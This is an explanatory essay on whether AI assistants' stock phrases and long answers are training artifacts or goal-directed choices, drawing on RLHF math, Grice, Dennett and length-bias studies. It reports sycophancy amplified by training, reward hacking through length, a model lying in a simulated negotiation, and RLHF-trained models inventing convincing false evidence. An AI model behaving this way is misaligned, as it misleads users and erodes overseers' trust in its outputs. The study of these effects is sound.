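# Telling an AI assistant's trained habits from goal-directed choices in conversation

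## How training produces habits and why readers see intentions in them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, which are programs that write text one piece at a time. Their developers have trained them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The assistants habitually write long replies, use lists, hedge in stock phrases and repeat certain words. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the systems available in October 2026, also lists praise for ordinary questions and further offers of help at the end of replies. A reader may attribute such a habit to a motive, as they would with a person, but it may instead be a by-product of training. Someone who confuses the two will either distrust a harmless mannerism or overlook a real attempt at influence.

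*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates its survey with PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on model replies. In one PRISM exchange, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", then warned that political positions can change and recommended checking the latest sources. Twenty of the reply's thirty-three words come after the answer.

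A suspicious reader of those twenty words might think the assistant is covering itself in case the name is wrong, or making a show of conscientiousness. A kinder reader sees concern for a user who might rely on outdated news. Both assume the assistant added the extra sentence to achieve something.

### From predicting text to answering questions

In the first stage of training, developers take a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. It writes by drawing a token from its own predictions, appending it and predicting again, and so continues text in the manner of its sources. If a passage about office-holders would usually carry a caveat, a base model tends to supply one because a caveat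 is a likely continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example replies that show how an assistant should answer. Liu and colleagues expect a model to pick up style and format, among other things, at this stage. The model also learns to do whatever the writers of the examples did regularly, including things nobody asked them to do.

Ideal replies are expensive to write, and people find it much easier to compare two replies than to compose one. So annotators look at two replies to the same prompt and mark the better. From many such marks a second model, the reward model, learns to give any reply a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

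$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the score. Annotators are equally likely to pick either reply if the scores are equal, and they pick the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

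The South African example shows how training can introduce a habit at this point. The other model in the comparison, Flan-T5-XXL, answered only "Jacob Zuma", the name of a former president. The annotator preferred GPT-4's reply, very likely because it was right, but that reply was also longer and more hedged. The record contains only the preference, so nothing in that one comparison separates correctness from length or hedging. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same confusion over tone, in which the reward model learns to reward confidence if a base model's confident answers are more often correct.

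Collecting more comparisons cancels out annotators' random errors but not a consistent bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Their proposal that stressful working conditions produce such a bias is still a hypothesis. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from comparisons into finished models, and researchers have since measured the bias towards length directly.

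The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes replies to sample prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Without a brake, this would push the assistant towards whatever odd text exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the SFT model:

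$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ stands for the assistant's probabilities over possible replies and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to each token. A good score therefore tends to raise the probability of everything in the reply, including the unnecessary warning as well as the correct name.

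A deployed model's behaviour also depends on the text that comes before the user's question. A company or developer can put a system prompt there, which is a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. The system prompt does not change the model's parameters, but it becomes part of $x$, the text the model responds to. A single hidden line can make the model add warnings it would otherwise leave out. Wu and colleagues point out that applications may also insert their own text, such as progress updates, so some of what appears on the screen may not be part of the model's reply.

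### How a slight preference becomes a conspicuous habit

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every reply starts from its old probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

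If a stock phrase appears in 10% of the starting model's replies and adds 0.2 to a reply's score, other things being equal, the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. The odds are the total probability of replies with the phrase divided by the total for replies without it, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Odds of 1 to 9 become 7.4 to 9, so the phrase now appears in about 45% of replies.

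By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that annotators choose the version with the phrase 55 times in 100. Few of them would notice such a faint preference in themselves. How far it carries depends on the price of drift:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies with the phrase (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% |

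These figures describe an ideal that real training only approaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO, a common algorithm for this stage, as one approximate way of reaching it. A real phrase will also not earn the same bonus in every context. The direction of the effect is more general than the numbers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of the result for any trait of a reply. Their main case is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user already believes. Under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if replies that have it score higher on average than replies that lack it. Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores count for more, so a few replies with exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

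Their analysis also shows why only some phrases become notorious. The size of the change depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's share at the start. With the same bonus and the same $\beta$, a phrase that starts in one reply in a thousand would end up in about seven in a thousand, and hardly anyone would remark on it. The conspicuous habits are likely to be those that earlier training had already made fairly common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text the base model already finds likely, even between equally correct replies, so conventional wording would both start out more common and be preferred by annotators. The paper also cautions that a loss of variety is common but not guaranteed, since some models come out more varied than the text they should match.

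Repeating the training strengthens the effect. Developers sometimes reset the penalty so that it measures change from the newly trained model, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, doing this $k$ times with the same reward is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. A second round with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the phrase from 45% to 86%.

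The calculation has no term for a reader, an expected reaction or a plan. It needs only a starting frequency and a score, and would give the same result if the "model" were a lookup table of replies and probabilities. The result can therefore be explained without a goal, but this doesn't show that the model has none. The same pressure could favour a model that predicted what annotators like and wrote accordingly.

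### Why readers look for a reason

When one person tells another more than necessary, it is usually sensible to ask why. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners work this out. He proposed that talk is normally cooperative and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more; others concern truth, relevance and clarity. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an assumption that would make the remark reasonable, and takes the speaker to have implied it. Grice called such an implied message an implicature.

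One of his examples is a concert review in which the reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. Readers wonder why the reviewer didn't just write "sang", and conclude that the performance was dreadful.

This reasoning applies only if the speaker could have used the short form and had a reason not to. The speaker must also have a communicative intention, which is an aim to affect the listener partly by getting the listener to recognise that aim. The reviewer wants readers to recognise the purpose of the clumsy phrase. (Padding meant to impress is different, since it tends to fail once the reader recognises its purpose.) A trained model may produce the long form simply because it is more probable.

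Grice doubted that the rule against excess information belonged among the maxims, because excess might merely waste time, but he also remarked that it could mislead hearers into thinking it had a particular point. In another of his examples, A wants to know whether something is true, and B says that it is, adds that it is certain, and lists the evidence. If A thinks the extra detail is "undesigned", A may start to doubt that B is so sure. If A thinks it is designed, B is hinting that the matter is open to dispute. Either way, A learns something about B's view of the question. An assistant's extra detail, however, may reflect only what annotators tended to prefer across thousands of other questions.

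Philosophers have found Grice's reasoning unreliable even for human speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* reports that the steps used to derive a familiar implicature can just as easily produce others that nobody intends, and that a derivation often looks convincing only because its conclusion was already known. Speakers also have aims besides informing, such as amusing people or hiding something. The warning about South African politics fits self-protection, showing off and concern about equally well, so a reader who picks one of these motives is relying mostly on a prior opinion of the assistant.

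Readers also respond to length itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this response in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They had three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, answer multiple-choice and trivia questions and explain each answer in nine styles, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest style, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, each in one style, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

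Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Participants also trusted short explanations more than the nine-word replies, with a Bayes factor above 100. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies, which the analysis counted as moderate evidence of no effect.

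The experiment shows that a long explanation can persuade people without informing them, at least under the conditions tested. The long explanations contained more reasoning as well as more words, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning, and the questions had short, fixed answers, unlike much of what people ask an assistant.

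Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the length of a model's answers, neither of which requires the model to have an aim. People's preference for detailed explanations may enter the model through RLHF, or a model that has committed to an answer may go on to produce whatever text best fits it. Their study does not show that the answers are long in order to persuade. It also found that the hedge "I am not sure" sharply lowered participants' confidence. Readers will therefore treat a stock hedge as information about the particular answer, even if the model attaches the same hedge to every answer.

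### Four explanations for one habit

The warning in the GPT-4 reply could have any of four explanations, which also apply to other habits. It may be a training artifact, a regularity that training produced and that the model does not use as a means to an end. It may follow an instruction in the system prompt, such as a line telling the model to mention that its information could be out of date. It may result from a company's product decision about which replies to reward, what the application displays or which version of the model to serve. Or it may be a goal-directed choice that serves a goal of the assistant's own. In that case, the model wrote the warning because of the effect it expected, and would have written something else if it had expected a different effect.

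Users can easily miss product decisions. Wu and colleagues report that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with a version less prone to repetition, and kept the name. A user comparing replies from before and after might have thought the assistant had decided to change its approach.

The explanations can also combine. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively validating. Standard evaluations and preference signals had not revealed the problem, and OpenAI later withdrew the update. Training had strengthened the habit, and product decisions determined when users encountered it. Similarly, if a system prompt calls for caution and the model already tends to hedge, the model may give more warnings than the prompt's writer wanted. A company may also ask annotators to favour a habit that serves the company's purpose, though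 the model does not use it to pursue any goal.

Tracing a habit to training does not rule out a goal. If an assistant has goals of its own, it most likely acquired them in training. Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for an assistant to have a goal.

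## Deciding what would count as a goal-directed choice

"Goal" has to be defined before a habit is studied, because a definition chosen afterwards can make almost any habit look purposeful. A goal-directed choice is one that would change if the model expected a different effect. This doesn't require consciousness or human-like desire. A chess program qualifies, because it compares moves by the positions they are likely to lead to and plays a different move if the comparison comes out differently.

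The definition concerns how the model selects a reply now. Most evidence about training concerns why certain replies succeeded in the past.

### Past selection and present aims

Training favours a reply because of an effect it had, such as an annotator preferring it or a reward model scoring it highly. One could easily infer from this that the assistant now writes such replies in order to win approval. Biologists have argued about the same kind of inference.

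Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. Natural selection built mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, and those mechanisms produce today's behaviour whether or not it still helps. Their example is Susan, who salts her eggs and needs no reason beyond liking them that way. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what evolved taste for salt produces the behaviour, and how that taste suited the need for salt and its supply in the Pleistocene. Someone who thinks organisms pursue fitness would instead ask how the salt improves Susan's chances of having descendants.

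The two descriptions lead to different predictions once the environment changes. *Adaptation executors*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients. If their taste buds pursued fitness, lettuce would start to taste delicious and cheeseburgers would not. In fact, taste buds carry out a preference that improved fitness when calories were scarce. A model's hedging habit may work the same way. If annotators rewarded warnings about outdated information, a model that simply carries out the habit may add one when a user asks who was president of the United States in 1862, even though the answer cannot go out of date.

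In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides trace the mistake to confusing evolution with the organism. Selection tends to increase fitness, so people call fitness the "goal" of evolution, and then treat it as the organism's goal too. They suspect this is natural because people have conscious access to their own planning but not to many of their intuitions about physical causes. Even physicists say that a muon "wants to decay", which is harmless unless someone takes the metaphor literally.

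None of this rules out goals. Tooby and Cosmides think that some evolved mechanisms probably do seek more immediate goals, such as staying warm. Training might likewise give a model a goal, such as leaving the user with no further questions, that differs from the score used to train it. A system can also pursue a goal by executing instructions, as a chess program does when it pursues a win. The important difference is whether the instructions include comparing expected results, as the chess program's search does and a taste for salt does not.

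Some habits may have had no useful effect even in training. Bones are white because they contain calcium, which makes them hard, and the whiteness is a side effect. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) stresses that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it. In the exchange about the South African president, the annotator may have chosen GPT-4's reply only because it gave the correct name. The warning would then be a side effect, like the whiteness of bone. If the annotator also liked the caution, the warning helped get the reply chosen. Neither history shows that a model now expects its warnings to have any effect.

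The philosopher Ruth Millikan based a general account of function on this kind of history. According to *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. A heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. An item can also derive a function from the device that produced it, if the device normally does its own job by producing such items.

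Millikan's account covers words and learned behaviours as well as organs. A phrase such as "it is worth noting" therefore already has a function from human writing, where it has survived partly because it directs attention. Whether training can add another function, such as winning approval, depends on how broadly one defines selection. Neander (1991) defines a biological trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which excludes the training of a network. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that Garson and Papineau accept other selection processes, including some in which nothing reproduces. Their version seems to fit a network whose tendencies grow stronger when they lead to reward. A phrase could then have the function of winning approval even in a model that has no expectations about approval.

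Millikan defines function by history and accepts that an exact double of a person, formed by chance from molecules, would have a heart that pumped blood but had no proper function. The double's scratching would also have no purpose. Similarly, a set of parameters could match an assistant's by accident. The copy would answer every user exactly as the original does, however the expected effects of its replies changed, but Millikan would deny it any purposes. Under the definition of a goal-directed choice, both assistants' replies are classified the same way, because the only criterion is how the replies depend on expected effects. Training history can suggest where a habit came from, but cannot establish it alone.

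### Which of Grice's steps a stock phrase could meet

Readers often assume more than a goal. They take a phrase as a hint, a compliment or an admission, and so credit the assistant with a communicative intention. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, says what such an intention involves. For a speaker to mean something by an utterance:

1. The speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief.
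2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to play a part in producing the effect.

Grice added the later conditions to exclude cases that meet the earlier ones. Suppose someone leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect the handkerchief's owner. This meets the first condition, but the plan depends on the detective not recognising the intention behind it, and nobody would say that the culprit told the detective anything. Showing a man a photograph of his wife with an admirer can meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third because the photograph would have made him suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene, however, would persuade him only if he took it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle.

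Suppose an assistant opens with "Great question!" The phrase may please the user without the assistant intending it to. Grice rejects a theory that explains meaning by learned tendencies to produce and respond to signs. He notes that people tend to put on a tail coat before a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that a dance is coming, yet putting on the coat does not *mean*, in Grice's sense, that there will be one. Similarly, an assistant may not mean anything in this sense by a phrase that training has made frequent and users have learned to enjoy.

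If the model wrote the phrase because it expected the user to respond warmly, the phrase would meet the first condition and count as goal-directed. Flattery usually meets only that condition, since it works best when the listener does not notice the attempt. Sincere praise meets all three conditions and also requires the speaker to have formed some opinion of the question. An assistant that praises good and bad questions alike gives no sign of having formed an opinion.

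A reader who suspects manipulation is therefore claiming less than one who finds a hidden message, because manipulation requires only that the assistant intend an effect, while a hidden message requires an intention that the assistant wants the reader to recognise.

The intention need not be a conscious plan. Grice said he did not want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly allows that having an intention may just mean that a thought explains the speaker's words, even if the speaker could not state it. The lack of a visible plan in an assistant's reply is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant had no intention.

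Finding information about the user's mind inside a model is also not enough to show that its reply was a goal-directed choice. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to predict whether a user wanted recognition or an evaluation. The information was present even in base models, yet three of the six did not act on it by default. The study concerns the user's intentions, not the model's own, but it shows that a model can represent something about its reader without that representation determining the reply.

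A phrase that meets none of Grice's conditions may still have an ordinary meaning, though philosophers disagree. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that, on the traditional view, one could not even say which words a speaker had produced without knowing the speaker's intentions. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a station employee who announces the next London train without caring whether anyone believes it. The announcement still seems to communicate something. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that a model's words might get their meaning from a language community's practices and past uses, without depending on the model's intentions. A user can therefore read a warning in its ordinary sense without deciding what, if anything, the assistant wanted to achieve with it.

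### Whether there is any further fact

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question how much of this matters. One can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or from what it ought to do given certain beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third method taking the intentional stance. Few people predict a chess computer's moves by tracing its circuits; they assume it wants to win and look for its best move. Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the full sense. If "it wants approval" predicts an assistant's replies well, there may be no further fact about whether the assistant really wants approval or only behaves as if it did.

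The objection has force against anyone who thinks goals require a feeling of wanting, but less against a criterion based on what the system would do. Dennett also used the example of a lectern to set a limit on the strategy. One could say that the lectern never moves because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description fits the lectern's behaviour but is useless, because anyone could already predict that a lectern would stay put.

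The same comparison works for a stock phrase. One description says that an assistant praises questions because it wants approval. Another says that it tends to begin with praise whenever a message looks like a question. Both predict praise in the next ordinary conversation, so seeing it there favours neither. The goal description has to do better in new cases. In symbols, let $c$ stand for the topic, wording and format of the request, and $e$ for what the model can expect its reply to achieve. The habit description says

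$$P(\text{praise} \mid c, e) = P(\text{praise} \mid c)$$

so that, once $c$ is fixed, the expected effect makes no difference. If the assistant wants approval, praise should become rarer where the model can tell that praise will win none, for instance because a program will discard everything except a number in the last line. Researchers have developed formal measures and behavioural tests along these lines.

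The comparison is harder than the equation suggests, because information about the reader usually changes the request too. If a user writes "I hate flattery", praise is less likely to please them, but the statement is also close to an instruction. An assistant trained to follow instructions may leave out the praise even if it has no goal of pleasing the user.

Either description can also be revised afterward to fit the results. If praise continues where it wins no approval, a defender of the goal description can say that the assistant wanted something else all along. If praise stops, a defender of the habit description can add an exception to the habit. Each side therefore has to state its description before seeing the new cases. The goal description is better if it correctly predicted how the assistant would respond to every change in the reader, while the habit description needed a new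 exception for each one.

Even if a goal description clearly predicted the assistant's replies better than a habit description, some philosophers would not be satisfied. A large enough table of stored replies could match the goal description in any finite set of tests without comparing outcomes. Dennett could accept the prediction as enough, while others would want evidence that the model compares outcomes internally. Under either view, the prediction matters to a user deciding whether to suspect a tactic.

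### The network and the character it writes

"The assistant wants approval" could be about the network that predicts tokens or the character whose lines the network writes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a view that depends on this distinction. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and present the view as a useful model but doubt that it is complete.

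A base model learns to continue stories, speeches and forum discussions, and doing this well requires some model of the people in them. If David in a story wants the same job as Linda, a good continuation must take his ambition into account. Marks and colleagues call the simulated characters personas. On their account, later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. They consider it reasonable to attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, as one does to David, even if it would be doubtful to attribute them to the network. Unlike David, the Assistant addresses a real reader, so its tactics would have real effects.

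Part of the evidence comes from how training generalises. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona selection model, the training made the whole character more malicious because malicious people are more likely than conscientious ones to secretly write insecure code. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but it no longer implied anything bad about its writer.

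Evidence from models' internal activity supports the same view. Researchers found a direction in that activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may make their view look better supported than it is, because features carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than features that later training created.

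The view could explain some habits that look like tactics. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues think that the network draws on human characters when it writes the Assistant's lines, and so sometimes writes them as a human would. A suspicious reader might instead conclude that Claude was posing as human to build rapport. Some Gemini models express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, and some of their emotional responses seem to make performance worse. These responses are easier to see as traits of a character than as means to an end.

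Stock phrases could work similarly. If training rewarded careful answers, the network may have settled on a careful character, and careful characters hedge. The hedge would then express a trait without being a tactic, much as a polite person thanks a bus driver without expecting anything in return. But characters can also have tactics. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it lied in negotiations to drive down costs. It is hard to explain such a lie without referring to its intended result.

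The persona selection model also has trouble explaining some replies. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then corrected itself and apologised. People rarely do this, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but the persona selection model becomes hard to refute if every reply unlike a person's counts as a failed portrayal.

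Their main open question is whether anything besides the character has goals. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Online discussions call this agent a shoggoth, after a fictional monster, and draw the Assistant as its mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant may want things, but the system running it does not.

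An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present. If a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, so someone who studied only their personalities would miss the drive towards it. Deception could arise in the same way. A network might deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020, and who would therefore be telling the truth as it knew it.

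One experiment counts against the idea that the trained network only predicts text. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if the coin landed tails. The model had to continue the *user's* message at the point where the result would appear. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The trained network may favor heads because it has preferences of its own, or because the Assistant's traits also affect text written in other voices. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations decide between the views.

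A trait of the Assistant should weaken when the network writes as someone else, but a goal of the network itself could persist. Anyone who claims that "the AI" wants something therefore needs to specify whether they mean the Assistant or the network.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

A model's effect on readers can easily be mistaken for its aim, as one experiment shows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to further train two small models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

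The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments on this task, the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model was rewarded for code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

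| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but evaluators found the later version's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Evaluators' laziness does not seem to explain the results, since they spent at least as long on the later outputs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

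Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry". "Unintended" means that the developers had not set out to produce a misleading model. It leaves open whether the model intended anything. Later accounts sometimes overstated how general the result was. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, called it a "real-world demonstration" of how a flawed reward can produce harmful behaviour.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code. The training program had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check answers against it. In these conditions, the model could still learn to give convincing answers but could seldom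 learn to give correct ones.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used the general reward model by restoring the passages, switching to a newer model that could read them in full, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another test, they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not the whole original result. The researchers did not rerun the human evaluations or repair the other two settings, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

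In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team argued that cutting long texts is common in practice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that "intentionality is a spectrum".

Even at face value, the original figures do not show that the model was trying to convince anyone. The reward models gave higher scores to arguments that sounded good, and training made such arguments more common. Training could select arguments for their past effect in this way even if the model had no expectations about its evaluators.

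The programming result looks even less like the pursuit of an aim. After RLHF, the incorrect programs were harder to read, which made it harder for evaluators to find the mistakes. But the reward came from automatic tests, and no reader took part in that stage of training, so the model could not have increased its reward by confusing one. Chandna and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on output length may have favoured dense code, in which case the difficulty for readers was a by-product.

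The question-answering model may have learned to predict what would convince people and written accordingly. Wen and colleagues compared the model before and after training. To detect an aim to convince, they would also have had to vary what the trained model was told about its evaluators, for example that some of them could see the relevant sentence, and check whether it still invented evidence.

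## Long answers: pressures that lengthen replies

Training can lead an assistant to answer a simple question in four paragraphs even if it isn't trying to impress. A reward model may give longer replies higher scores, or the formula that updates the assistant may treat long and short replies differently even when their rewards are equal. Both are forms of length bias, a tendency to favour longer replies regardless of their content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models come to exploit flaws in their rewards, says the most common kind of exploitation involves writing style, especially length.

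### Reward models that favour longer replies

Researchers noticed early on that replies grew longer during RLHF, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO, the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons between replies. In WebGPT, human annotators had compared long answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes to compare technical answers from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote the replies, and those it had been instructed to make unhelpful counted as the worse ones, with no human judges involved.

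A higher average reward after RLHF could mean better replies or merely longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared replies from before and after training within each band. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more replies:

$$G_{\text{non-length}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

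Here $n_b$ is the number of replies in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of replies, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in the band. If RLHF had taught the model to write better replies of every length, this figure would be close to the total gain in reward. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, but nearly all of that came from replies moving into longer bands, and the gain within bands was only 0.02, or 2% of the total.

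The WebGPT figure is rough because few replies from before training were as long as those from after it. A stronger penalty for drift kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%. The share was much larger on Stack, perhaps because replies there were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score that depends only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

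For WebGPT, the length-only reward used a target length $L$ of 156 tokens. Any reply of 156 tokens gets the maximum score of 1, and any reply of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. When language models standing in for human judges compared the trained models' replies with those from the SFT model, the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
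|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The simulated judges may themselves favour long replies, which would make a length-only reward look better than it is. But on WebGPT, extra length alone was not enough to win most comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight replies from the SFT model, the replies averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained with the length-only reward averaged only 118 tokens but won 56%. They suspect that the drift penalty made the difference. It discourages repetitive text, which is improbable under the starting model, so adding description may have been the easiest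 way to gain length. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

In the original comparisons, longer replies won only slightly more often than shorter ones. Always guessing that the longer reply had won would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 55.7% corresponds to a score lead of about 0.23, close to the bonus of 0.2 in the earlier stock-phrase example.

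The reward models exaggerated this preference for longer replies. Within sets of eight replies to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The models seem to have learned little from most comparisons. They were confident about a small set of easy ones, in which the longer reply had usually won. When they were confident but wrong, they had usually scored the longer reply higher.

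Balancing the data by length helped only sometimes. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, at every length difference, the longer reply won as often as the shorter one. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62. On WebGPT it vanished, but the reward model then agreed with annotators only 53% of the time. Balancing worked better on Stack, where training with the balanced reward model produced replies of 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF. Judges preferred these replies to the standard model's 57% of the time.

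### The shape of the bias and attempts to correct it

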